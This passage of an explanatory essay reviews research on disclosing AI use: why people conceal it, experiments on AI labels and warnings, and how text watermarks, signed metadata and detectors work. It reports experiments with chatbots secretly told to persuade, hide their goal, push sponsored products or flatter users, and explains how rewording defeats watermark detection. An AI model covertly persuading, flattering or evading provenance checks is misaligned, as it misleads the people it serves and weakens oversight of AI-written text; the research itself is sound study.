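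But that doesn't justify being more suspicious of people who disclose their AI use. Nobody had disclosed the AI use in most of the newspaper articles, and a reporter who is open about using AI may check its output more carefully. If so, readers who mark down only disclosed work are penalizing the wrong people. The engineers in the study by Acar and colleagues had even less excuse, since they could see the code.

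The penalty also depends on the type of task. In the last experiment by Reif and colleagues, 1,006 people judged candidates for manual tasks, such as handwriting notes, or digital ones, such as sending personalized emails. The penalty disappeared for the digital tasks, where AI users seemed slightly better suited to the work. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people object much more to AI in social tasks than in practical ones such as writing code or organizing schedules. A dismissal letter is unusually personal for office writing, so the penalty in the warehouse experiment may be unusually large. The analyst's bridge estimate is technical, so she may face a smaller penalty, although the engineers did penalize AI use for code.

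### Shame, rules and help that seems too slight

The experiments on trust mainly explain why people stay silent out of shame, the fear of looking lazy or incompetent. People can feel this shame even where AI is allowed, and a clearer rule won't remove it. The shame should weaken if managers openly use AI themselves.

Fear of punishment is different because it depends on the rule. The Michigan Daily, a student newspaper in the study by Russell and colleagues, bans generative AI for producing content and says it can fire anyone who uses it, so a writer there who disclosed AI use would be admitting to an offence. Bans on AI in peer review create the same problem. After the cancer research journals introduced one in late 2023, the number of reviews flagged by the detector fell at first but then rose again, and in 2024 it flagged 4.8% of reviews. At every JAMA Network journal, reviewers declared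 AI use in fewer than 1% of reviews, and Perlis and colleagues suggest that guidance against using AI may be one reason.

People may also not mention AI because they think it helped too little to be worth disclosing. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer science researchers how necessary it was to disclose AI use for 21 tasks. On average, they considered disclosure usually necessary for proposing hypotheses, but rarely necessary for finding relevant literature or making a paper more readable. They also thought it less necessary when a person had done most of the work and checked the AI's output closely. Conference policies often leave this judgment to authors. Some require disclosure of any use, but none of the four major computing societies' policies specify what details to include.

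The JAMA Network's question covers editing as well as writing, so this excuse is less plausible there. Half of the authors who declared AI use said they used it for language and editing. The low overall rate of declared use probably reflects some shame or carelessness as well as confusion. An employer could distinguish these causes by asking some staff anonymously and others by name, and by giving some a general question and others a list of specific tasks. Higher rates of reported use among anonymous staff would suggest shame or fear, and higher rates among staff given the list would suggest that people hadn't realized their use counted.

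What people think is worth mentioning is a poor guide to how much AI influenced the result. A literature search determines which evidence the writer reads, even though it sounds like a minor task. The bridge analyst might disclose that a model had tidied up her prose but not that she had earlier asked it for "a rough range". That range moved her estimate from 40 weeks to 48, while the changes to her prose had no effect on the council's decision.

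## Whether labels and warnings change how much people rely on AI

Suppose the analyst mentions that she got the rough range from a language model, and her note stays in the final document. The councillors may trust her a little less, as people did in the experiments on disclosure. But they have to decide on a 48-week closure, and they can't tell from the note whether that figure is too high, too low or about right.

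How readers can use a disclosure depends on its content. An identity disclosure shows that AI wrote or helped write a text. A quality disclosure shows how often the AI is right. An intent disclosure shows what the AI, or whoever set it up, is trying to get readers to believe or do.

The earlier rule for combining estimates by their accuracy shows how much each kind of disclosure could matter. Suppose a councillor guesses 40 weeks, the report's estimate is 48, and she thinks each is typically off by 10 weeks. She gives the report a weight of 0.5 and ends up at 44 weeks.

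If she learns only that a model helped, and she considers models about as good as engineers at making such estimates, the weight she gives the report's estimate doesn't change and she stays at 44 weeks. If she learns that the model's past estimates were typically off by 20 weeks, the variance of the advice rises from 100 to 400, the weight falls to 0.2, and she ends up at 41.6 weeks. If she learns that the department set up the model to give cautious figures, which run about 6 weeks too long, she can first subtract 6 from the report's 48. That gives 42, and she ends up at 41 weeks.

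By this rule, an identity label should change her estimate only if she already believes AI is better or worse than whoever she thought had written the report.

### Labels that only identify the AI

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes a July 2024 experiment with 1,601 Americans. Participants rated their support for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, then read a message GPT-4o had written in favour of it and rated their support again. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

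The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The label made no significant difference to this increase, although 94.6% of people who saw the AI label believed it. The increase was 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label (95% interval 1.73 smaller to 1.96 larger), so the label is unlikely to have removed as much as a fifth of the messages' effect.

Readers may slightly prefer a human expert. The messages moved people 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human one (2.89 less to 0.80 more). Among people who believed the label they saw, the gap was 1.82 points, which just missed statistical significance. The AI label also described the model as an expert, so it combined disclosure with a claim about quality. A plain "AI-generated" label might have been less persuasive.

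Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults from a nationally representative sample an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" and a small AI icon. These readers rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale than the other half did, but they were about as likely to support the policy.

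The experiment provides limited evidence about reliance because it can't show whether the articles persuaded anyone. Everyone read an article, and the researchers asked for opinions only afterwards. If the articles didn't persuade readers, the label had no influence to reduce. Readers who saw the label were also less interested in learning more about the policy, which counts against the hope that labels will encourage people to look into a subject more carefully.

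Identity labels have done no better in live conversations. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for a set position (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). Support for that position rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. A planned equivalence test ruled out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people shown the label, 97.8% remembered it, so few had overlooked it.

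Labels on misleading images have had more effect. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts containing AI images that fact-checkers or journalists had flagged as misleading. In the first of two experiments, labeling an image "AI-generated" reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and labeling it as manipulated reduced belief by 0.27. The AI label had little effect on whether people said they would share the post.

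One plausible reason for the difference is that a photograph is evidence that an event happened, and a viewer who learns that AI made the picture loses that evidence. An argument for paying college athletes, however, is equally strong whoever wrote it. The bridge estimate is somewhere in between. The number is the same whatever its source, but a councillor who assumed that 48 weeks came from an engineer's inspection loses a reason to trust the estimate if it came from a chatbot.

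### Disclosing what the AI is trying to do

A third group in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr saw the AI label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and an order to conceal its goal. Support rose by 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the others. People argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label.

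The experiment can't separate the effects of the different parts of that disclosure. Learning that a chatbot has been told to hide its purpose would make most people wary. A more honest campaign would have no such instruction to disclose, so its disclosure might have a smaller effect. It's also unclear whether halving the shift left people better informed, because the chatbot used facts and evidence, and some of its arguments may have been good.

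Disclosing intent had much less effect when people were choosing a book. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran two experiments in which 2,012 people picked an e-book to receive. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When a chatbot was instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% when a conventional search page ranked those books higher.

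Another group used the same kind of persuasive chatbot, but the researchers warned participants beforehand that it would promote certain books and labeled each of those books "Sponsored". In this group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, 5.7 points lower than in the group without the warning and labels. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the reported standard errors are compatible with anything from no reduction to one of about 12 points.

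Some people apparently didn't take in the warning. When the researchers later asked which books the chatbot had favoured, average accuracy in the warned group was only 35.1%. Participants could also swap their book for a dollar. After the researchers explained the experiment, the share who kept the book fell by 5 points among warned participants and by about the same amount among those who had not been warned, so the explanation may have been new to both groups.

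Ignoring the label may also have been reasonable. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were probably no worse than the others, and someone with no strong preference lost little by taking one.

When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the books without people noticing, only 40.7% of them chose a sponsored one, and hardly anyone could identify the promotion. The chatbot was less persuasive when it had to be subtle, so influence that is harder to detect isn't necessarily stronger.

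### A conflict of interest with no direction

In an experiment in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), choosing the wrong fund cost participants money. They decided how much to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value.

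For someone investing 100 units per period, the first fund leaves (100 − 2) × 0.91, or 89.2 units, before any change in the index. The second leaves (100 − 6) × 0.97, or 91.2, so it is better for this person however the index moves. For anyone investing 66 units or less, the first is better. More than a third of people without advice got this wrong.

Some participants could consult a chatbot that was given the amount they were investing and secretly instructed to promote a randomly chosen fund. One group saw it as a neutral AI adviser. Another learned that it came from their bank and that a participant playing the bank would receive a bonus depending on their choice. Another group chatted with a human adviser and was told that the adviser had a similar financial interest.

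| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human adviser, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The chatbot was about equally influential whether or not people knew the bank had an interest. When it promoted the worse fund, the difference between the two groups had a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the disclosure may have protected a few people. The neutral and bank groups also took part on different days, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable than if people had been fully randomly assigned.

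The investors knew that the bank stood to gain from their decision, but not which fund would earn it the bonus. That may not have helped them much, and the rule for combining estimates suggests why. If the councillor knows that somebody has pushed the estimate by 6 weeks but not in which direction, she can't subtract anything and can only treat the report as less precise. This raises the report's variance from 100 to 136 and lowers its weight from 0.5 to 0.42. Her final estimate falls by about half a week, compared with 3 weeks when she knew the direction.

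People followed the human adviser less closely than the bank's chatbot. Greubel and colleagues used an exploratory analysis of the conversations to look for a reason, and they think the chatbot argued more persuasively. The result doesn't show that people are more suspicious of a human's conflict of interest, because no group had a human adviser whose conflict was hidden.

### Warning people about flattery

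A warning can also describe how an AI tends to behave. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines warnings about sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone, with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as justified.

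Some people saw no banner above the chat. Others saw a banner that identified the chatbot as AI, but it had no detectable effect on any measured outcome, including their opinion of the chatbot. A more explicit banner warned that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong", and the strongest version added that such agreement had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

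Both warnings reduced people's trust in the chatbot, how objective they thought it was and how likely they were to use it again. The reductions were between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. But neither warning reliably changed how far people thought they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologize or make amends. The warnings given to writers in the experiments on autocomplete and political paragraphs were similarly ineffective.

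The paper's title overstates the contrast between perception and influence. The two warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, which is not much smaller than some of the significant effects on trust. The 95% intervals extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, so the results don't rule out an effect of 0.15, which the researchers had chosen before the experiment as the smallest that would matter. The evidence against a meaningful effect is firmer for making amends, where the strongest warning had an estimated effect of almost exactly zero and the interval excludes an improvement of 0.15.

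The experiment also had no group that used a chatbot that didn't flatter, so it can't show how much influence there was for the warnings to remove. The researchers expected some because earlier experiments had found that flattering chatbots make people less willing to repair a conflict.

### Disclosing how accurate the AI is

Readers can use an accuracy figure more directly than a warning. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave 545 Americans transcripts from a 1950s television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in each of five transcripts. They then saw an AI's guesses and could keep their own or switch, with a $3 bonus at stake.

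The researchers selected transcripts so that the AI was right about one, two or three of the five. Half of the participants learned the AI's accuracy before deciding whether to switch.

| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI's guess, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Final guesses correct, accuracy hidden | Final guesses correct, accuracy disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
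| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

When the accuracy was hidden, people relied on all three systems about equally. Disclosing it reduced switching to the two weaker ones and made no significant difference for the best one. This selectivity is useful because a reader who distrusts all AI advice will also reject the good advice.

People's expectations explain the pattern fairly well. On average, they expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time, whichever version they had. A disclosed accuracy of 60% therefore matched their expectations, while 20% and 40% fell below them. By the same logic, a figure well above what people expect might increase their reliance, but the experiment did not include one.

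Less reliance didn't always produce better answers. With the 40% system, people who knew its accuracy ended up with more correct guesses. With the 20% system, final scores were nearly identical whether or not people knew its accuracy, although Bhattacharya and colleagues credit disclosure with keeping people's final guesses from being less accurate than their first ones. Even when people knew the accuracy of this system, the worst one, they switched to its answer in 14% of cases. They had no good reason to switch, since picking one of the three contestants at random is right a third of the time.

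In a newer study, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people had to discover for themselves how accurate an AI assistant was. They answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of their answers with the assistant. In the earlier discussions, the assistant always argued for the correct answer with some people and always for the wrong one with others.

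When people saw the correct answer after each discussion, they learned which assistant to believe. The reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. When they didn't see the correct answers, the unreliable assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%. Five minutes of conversation on each question evidently wasn't enough for people to recognize an assistant that was always wrong.

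The bridge councillors vote without feedback. They will learn how long the closure took only afterwards, when they may be considering another project with another analyst. The city could partly make up for this by recording its AI-assisted forecasts alongside the outcomes and printing the average error in the next report. A general accuracy figure for the model would be less useful, because a system that answers physics questions well may be poor at forecasting bridge repairs.

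### Why opinions of a source can change without changing decisions

Readers can use what they know about an article's author when asked whether the article is accurate, but asking whether they support basic income directs their attention to the policy and the arguments they have just read about it. If those arguments seem sound, readers have little reason to reject them because of a label. Gallegos and colleagues suspect that labels have especially little effect on AI messages because these tend to rely on logic and evidence, which people find credible from almost any source. A moving personal story might become less persuasive than such a message would once readers learn that it didn't happen to anyone.

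*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* found a similar difference between how people rated advice and whether they recommended following it. Participants read a story in which someone received advice attributed to a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. In one part of the study, the stated source accounted for about 3% of the variation in how credible participants found the advice, but only 1% of the variation in whether they thought the person should take it.

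A label may work mainly by telling people what kind of thing they are looking at. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) found that labels on pictures of faces affected brain responses associated with categorizing and re-evaluating an image, but not a response associated with emotion. The study didn't test reports, but a councillor who sees "AI-assisted" on one could similarly categorize it as AI and still have to decide whether 48 weeks is right.

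An AI label can even mislead readers. In an experiment with 433 people in the *Journal of Science Communication*, Lin and Zhang found that the label made correct science texts seem less credible. It often made false ones seem more credible, according to The Debrief's account of the study, so readers who treated the label as a sign of quality were worse at telling true from false. An evidence review described by the Social Science Research Council found that labels reduce credibility modestly on average, though results vary widely, and advised against relying on labels alone.

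### Readers who already know, and readers who don't suspect

The identity disclosure in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment may have failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Between 98% and 99% of people in every group said afterwards that they had talked to one, including the group that saw no label. Nearly 30% of that unlabelled group also remembered seeing a label. The result is therefore poor evidence about documents that look as if a person wrote them. The researchers make a similar point about social media feeds, where people may not know who or what produced a post.

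Readers of official documents often have no such clue. The ACLU, a US civil liberties organization, describes a study in which 92 senior police officers, who had spent an average of 22 years approving reports, looked at 80 police reports. An AI product had drafted 20 of them. The officers did no better than chance at identifying those 20, so labels would have given them information they couldn't get from reading the reports.

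Even when readers learn something new about who wrote a text, they may not change how much they rely on it. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 39% of people who saw no label thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure. So many readers must have learned something new from the AI label, yet it didn't make the messages less persuasive. This makes the study better evidence about ordinary-looking documents than the chatbot experiments, although its readers were online volunteers judging short arguments about policies they mostly hadn't thought much about.

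Members of a council or board can also respond in ways that participants in these experiments couldn't. They can ask the analyst what she typed, send the report back or pay for a second estimate. If a label leads even one member to do so, it could change the decision without lowering anyone's initial opinion of the number. No experiment described here gave readers these options and tracked what happened. The nearest evidence isn't encouraging. The label on the basic income article made readers less curious, and the "AI-generated" label on images didn't make people more likely to say they would look for more information.

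### Labels that reach a later reader

In a few experiments, participants learned that someone else had used AI. They included customers in the savings bank study and people who imagined visiting an eye doctor. What they learned about the AI did not reliably change either group's willingness to follow the advice. In written comments to Schaffernak and colleagues, participants in the eye-doctor experiments said they worried that a faulty AI suggestion could bias the doctor, and that they would trust her more if she stayed independent of it. They seem to have wanted to know what the AI had contributed to the decision, which they couldn't learn just from being told that the doctor had used AI.

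The later reader can also be an AI model. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) took 150 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, changed only the statement about how the authors had used AI, and had AI reviewers rate them. No reviewer's ratings changed significantly when the statement mentioned help with writing, code or research. There was some evidence of lower ratings when it described an AI agent doing the research or an AI as the author. If the bridge report goes to an office that uses a model to summarize incoming documents, an ordinary disclosure may similarly have little effect on the model, which might also leave it out of the summary.

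*Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis*, a registered study, offers policymakers research summaries described as produced by experts, by AI, or by AI under expert supervision. It measures which summary they choose, so it can show whether they avoid AI-labelled evidence but not how much they rely on it once they have it.

No published experiment seems to have tracked a label as far as a third reader, or tested whether it still affects anyone after the document has been summarized and signed off. In the bank and eye-doctor studies, the researchers wrote the disclosure and gave it directly to participants. In an office, the disclosure would reach the councillors only if the analyst, her department head and the chief engineer all kept it in, and the councillors would read it next to the signature of someone they trust.

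Readers can sometimes protect themselves better by checking a document than by reading a label on it. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report about it. Errors in the report distorted what they remembered. Actively looking for errors largely reduced the problem, as did watching an officer's body camera footage. The closest equivalent for the bridge would be to attach the inspection records and the dates of past closures to the report, and ask one councillor to look for mistakes before the vote.

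## What watermarks, metadata and detectors can show about a finished text

If the department head cuts the analyst's note about the model, the council can still look for traces of AI in the report itself. Some AI companies hide a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in the text their models write. Some also attach a signed record to the files their models produce. Independent detection software instead looks for wording typical of language models.

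### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random. Often several tokens would do equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A watermark leaves its pattern in choices like this one.

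*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for watermarking text as a model generates it. Before each new token, the software uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list always contains the same share g of the vocabulary, for example half, but which tokens are on it depends on the previous token. The software then raises the scores of the green tokens a little. The model usually picks a green token when many tokens are plausible, but when only one makes sense, such as "Obama" after "Barack", it picks that one whichever list it is on.

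Someone who knows the secret rule for making the lists can rebuild them later and count the green tokens, without access to the model. A writer who doesn't know the rule should use green tokens only as often as chance predicts. The checker measures how far the count is above that level:

z = (green tokens − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

T is the number of tokens checked, gT is the expected count in unmarked text, and the denominator is the standard deviation, or how much that count typically varies by chance.

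Suppose the checker tests a 200-token passage of the bridge report and g is 0.5. Unmarked text should have about 100 green tokens, give or take 7. If the passage has 130, z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should exceed only about three times in 100,000. In their test, watermarked 200-token passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and 98.4% reached the threshold. The passages that missed it were mostly ones where the model had little freedom in its choice of words, typically because it was reproducing text it had memorized.

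False alarms are more common in practice than the formula implies, according to *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025). Repetition can cause some of them. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human article that uses the full name 20 times gets 20 green tokens from that name. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated pair only once.

Claude's watermark, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, works a little differently. A model normally uses a random number to choose between suitable words. With the watermark, a secret key and the last few words determine the choice instead, and a checker with the key tests whether the text fits those choices. But it too needs a reasonably long text with plenty of free choices between words.

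### What editing does to a watermark

If the analyst rewrites half of the 200 tokens by hand, the 100 she leaves alone still include about 65 green ones. The 100 she writes include about 50, as any human text would. The total is now 115, so z falls to 15/7.07, or about 2.1. Unmarked text scores that high about one time in 50, and a checker with a threshold of 4 would report no watermark.

A stronger watermark can survive the same editing. If the passage had started with 159.5 green tokens, the average in the 2023 test, it would still have about 130 after she rewrote half of it. A watermark is also easier to detect after editing if the passage is longer. An 800-token passage in which 65% of the tokens are green has a z-score of 8.5 before editing and 4.2 after she rewrites half.

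These calculations assume that she rewrites whole paragraphs. Scattered changes weaken the watermark more, because changing one token also changes the green list for the next. If she replaced a random half of the tokens, only about a quarter of the tokens would be unchanged and still follow the same token as before. That would leave about 108 green tokens and a z of about 1.1. The effect is larger when the green list depends on more than one previous token. If it depends on four, the watermark survives only where five tokens in a row are intact, so changing a random quarter of the tokens would destroy it at about three-quarters of positions.

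OpenAI's tests of its own watermark, textGrain, also show that detection falls steeply when the wording changes. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company set its detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. At that setting, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. The rate was substantially lower for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%.

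The results in *ByteMark* (2026) look more favourable. It tested five watermarking methods after randomly deleting about 15% of the words or inserting a similar number of random tokens. For four of them, including SynthID, a marked text still had a better than 95% chance of scoring higher than a human one. But a marked text can outscore nearly all human text and still score too low to trigger the detector. For example, a passage whose z-score falls from 8 to 3 would miss a threshold of 4. The checker could lower the threshold, but this would cause more false alarms.

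### Who marks text, and who can check it

The large AI companies began marking text widely only in 2026, when EU law started to require it. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Google used the SynthID watermark but found no text watermark at Anthropic. OpenAI had developed a text watermark but not deployed it, partly because it feared stigmatizing people who write English as a second language.

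The position in late 2026 is as follows.

| Company | Text that carries a watermark | Who can check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output from all 19 Claude models on its current list, worldwide | Eligible organizations such as regulators, media and researchers, and some businesses |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible users in the EU, with an option for software developers anywhere | Approved researchers and expert organizations |
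| Google | Gemini output | In November 2025, approved journalists, media professionals and researchers |

The Anthropic details come from the company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, which adds that six older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how the model chooses words. The OpenAI details come from Rijo's report on the October launch, when the company expected to reach ChatGPT and Codex users within weeks. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has built SynthID into the version of Gemini that customers use. Meta and Microsoft have agreed to the EU's rules, according to Information Age, but agreeing doesn't show that they mark text yet.

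If a city manager in Georgia asked ChatGPT for an ordinance today, the text would have no watermark by default, but text from a current Claude model would have one. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can leave the watermark out, because the software running the model adds it while generating the text.

The councillors can't run the check themselves. Each company has its own key, so they would need someone with access to every company's detector, and would have to share the report with that person. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology "with significant limitations", and the company says it is restricting its detector because it could miss watermarks or raise false alarms. A public detector would also let people edit a text until the mark disappeared. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, made the 2022 proposal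 that started the family of methods Claude's watermark belongs to. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Aaronson is still "disappointed" that the public has no effective tool.

Without a key, it is hard to establish that a model watermarks its text. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, repeatedly asked Claude models to write out a sentence containing a long number and then choose one of four fruits. If a watermark influenced the choice, the preferred fruit should change with the number. An established version of this test found no such shift in Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic says that the model's text carries a watermark. A redesigned version found a shift in Fable but not in two Claude models that weren't yet watermarked. However, Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some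 numbers than for others, so the result was inconclusive under rules fixed in advance. After Anthropic added watermarks to the other two models, one of them showed a shift of the same size. This makes a watermark the most likely explanation, but reaching that conclusion took thousands of requests and depended on Anthropic happening to watermark the other models.

### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its visible contents. Software can add a signed record called a Content Credential, using an open standard named C2PA after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. OpenAI describes this record as information about where the content came from, how it was created or edited, and who signed that information. The cryptographic signature lets people check who issued the record and whether anyone has altered it.

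The signature on an AI-made file usually belongs to the company behind the tool, not the person who used it. When Claude produces a supported file, such as a PNG or JPEG image, it attaches a credential recording that Claude made or processed the file. The credential does not identify the user. Camera manufacturers and photo-editing software makers use the same credential standard.

Anyone can read these credentials in a web browser with Anthropic's free tool, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, but the tool doesn't check text for watermarks. A council with the original image file could therefore check a chart in the bridge report, but not the paragraphs around it.

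The credential is attached to the file, not to the words in it. If the analyst copies three paragraphs from a signed file into the city's report template, the credential stays in the original file, although a watermark would move with the words. If she copies them from a chat window, there may never have been a signed file. Images can also lose their credentials, for example when someone uploads, resizes or screenshots them, or converts them to another format.

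A missing credential is very weak evidence that nobody used AI. A valid one is good evidence that the named tool handled the file, though the tool may only have converted it.

### Detection software and human readers

Detection software such as Pangram works without a company's key or cooperation. The best detectors are now very accurate on texts written entirely by a human or entirely by AI. In the independent test, Pangram's error rates were below 0.1% for human texts and at most 3.8% for AI texts.

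Detectors have more trouble with documents that people and AI wrote together. One detector flagged fewer than half of the medical papers whose authors acknowledged using AI. Some of those authors may have used it only to tidy a few sentences, so not every negative result was a mistake. But anyone who took "not flagged" to mean "no AI" would have been wrong about most of those papers. Most office documents are probably more like these papers than like the all-human or all-AI samples used in accuracy tests.

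People do much worse than the best software. The police officers who looked for AI-drafted reports did no better than chance, and readers of legal advice did only slightly better. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments, in which readers mostly performed at or slightly above chance. In one, experienced teachers could sometimes identify high-quality AI-written essays but not poor ones, perhaps because they didn't expect AI to write badly.

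Milička and colleagues then tested whether practice helps. They showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which the person had written. Half of the participants learned after each pair whether they were right. This group improved significantly and became better at judging their own accuracy. Participants who got no feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident.

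A councillor who feels strongly that the bridge report "sounds like ChatGPT" is like the people without feedback, since nobody tells her whether she was right. Her task is also harder because she has one document instead of a pair to compare, and an earlier study found that people are less accurate with single texts. Skills learned on GPT-4o may not carry over to newer models.

### When few documents are AI-written

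A false positive rate of 1% sounds low, but it doesn't mean that 99% of flagged documents are AI-written. That share also depends on how common AI-written documents are:

share of flags that are correct = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of documents written by AI, d is the share of those the checker detects, and f is the share of human-written documents it wrongly flags.

Suppose a regional government checks 10,000 reports. Checker A, like OpenAI's detector on 200-token passages, detects 80% of AI-written reports and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. Checker B detects 96.2% and wrongly flags 0.1%, which are roughly Pangram's worst rates in the independent test.

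| AI-written reports | A: correct flags | A: false flags | A: share correct | B: correct flags | B: false flags | B: share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 80 | 95% | 1,924 | 8 | 99.6% |
| 500 | 400 | 95 | 81% | 481 | 10 | 98% |
| 100 | 80 | 99 | 45% | 96 | 10 | 91% |
| 10 | 8 | 100 | 7% | 10 | 10 | about 50% |

If only 100 of the reports are AI-written, most of the people whose reports checker A flags didn't use AI to write them. Checker B does far better, but it would still wrongly flag about ten people's reports.

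Editing makes flags rarer and less reliable. If rewording cut checker A's detection rate to 17%, the checker would find 17 of the 100 AI-written reports and still wrongly flag 99 human ones, so only 15% of its flags would be correct. Its negative results would be nearly useless too, because 0.8% of the reports it didn't flag would be AI-written, compared with 1% of all reports.

The same checker can also help estimate how many reports are AI-written. With 100 AI-written reports and no editing, checker A flags 179 reports, or 1.79%. Subtracting the expected false alarms and correcting for misses gives (1.79 − 1) / (80 − 1), which is 1%, the true share. This estimate is right even though more than half of the individual flags are wrong, but it depends on accurate error rates for the kind of document involved. Assuming a false positive rate of 1.5% instead of 1% would lower the estimate to about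 0.4%.

A flag on a single report is a reason to ask the analyst for her notes and drafts. Disciplining her on the flag alone would be unfair, at least where few of her colleagues write with AI.

### Who wrote the words and what shaped the conclusion

Even a perfect checker would establish only where words or files came from. An official can ask a model whether to approve a permit, follow its recommendation and then write the reasons herself. Her document would contain no watermark, credential or AI phrasing, although the recommendation may have determined the outcome. The model's answer also led the analyst to raise her figure from 40 weeks to 48, but a single number is far too short to carry a detectable pattern, and she chose it herself.

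An AI outline can also shape a document without supplying much of its text. Gartenberg and colleagues, who measured AI writing in submissions to the journal they edit, disclose that they used Claude to outline their own discussion section and smooth out awkward phrasing. The outline may have affected which points they discussed and in what order. A detector would have had little chance of picking up that influence if they had written out the points in their own words.

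A text can also carry a watermark when a person did the reasoning. Suppose an engineer inspects a bridge, works out her own estimate, writes the report in Polish and then has Claude translate it. Claude chooses every word of the translation, so the whole text carries the watermark, but the estimate and the reasons are hers. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

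It is less clear what happens when AI only corrects someone's writing. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that cleaning up a press release with Claude could give it an AI signature. Stan's *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (2026) makes a similar point about proofreading. Anthropic replies that light proofreading leaves nearly all the words as the person wrote them, so there may be too few corrections to detect.

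Under the green-list formula, whether a watermark is detectable depends on how much of the text a model replaced. Suppose a person writes 1,000 tokens, a model replaces some of them in one continuous passage, and 65% of its replacements are green. If it replaces 30 tokens, the text should have about 505 green tokens and a z of 0.3, too low to distinguish it from human writing. If it replaces 300 while "improving the flow", the count rises to 545 and z to about 2.8. That is below the strict threshold of 4 but above the threshold of about 2.3 that gives a 1% false positive rate. People who ask for a grammar check don't always notice whether the model made the smaller or the larger change.

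The number of words an AI changes is also a poor guide to how much it changed the meaning. While correcting the grammar of the student essay on self-driving cars, a model changed the essay's conclusion by editing a few words, too few to carry a detectable watermark.

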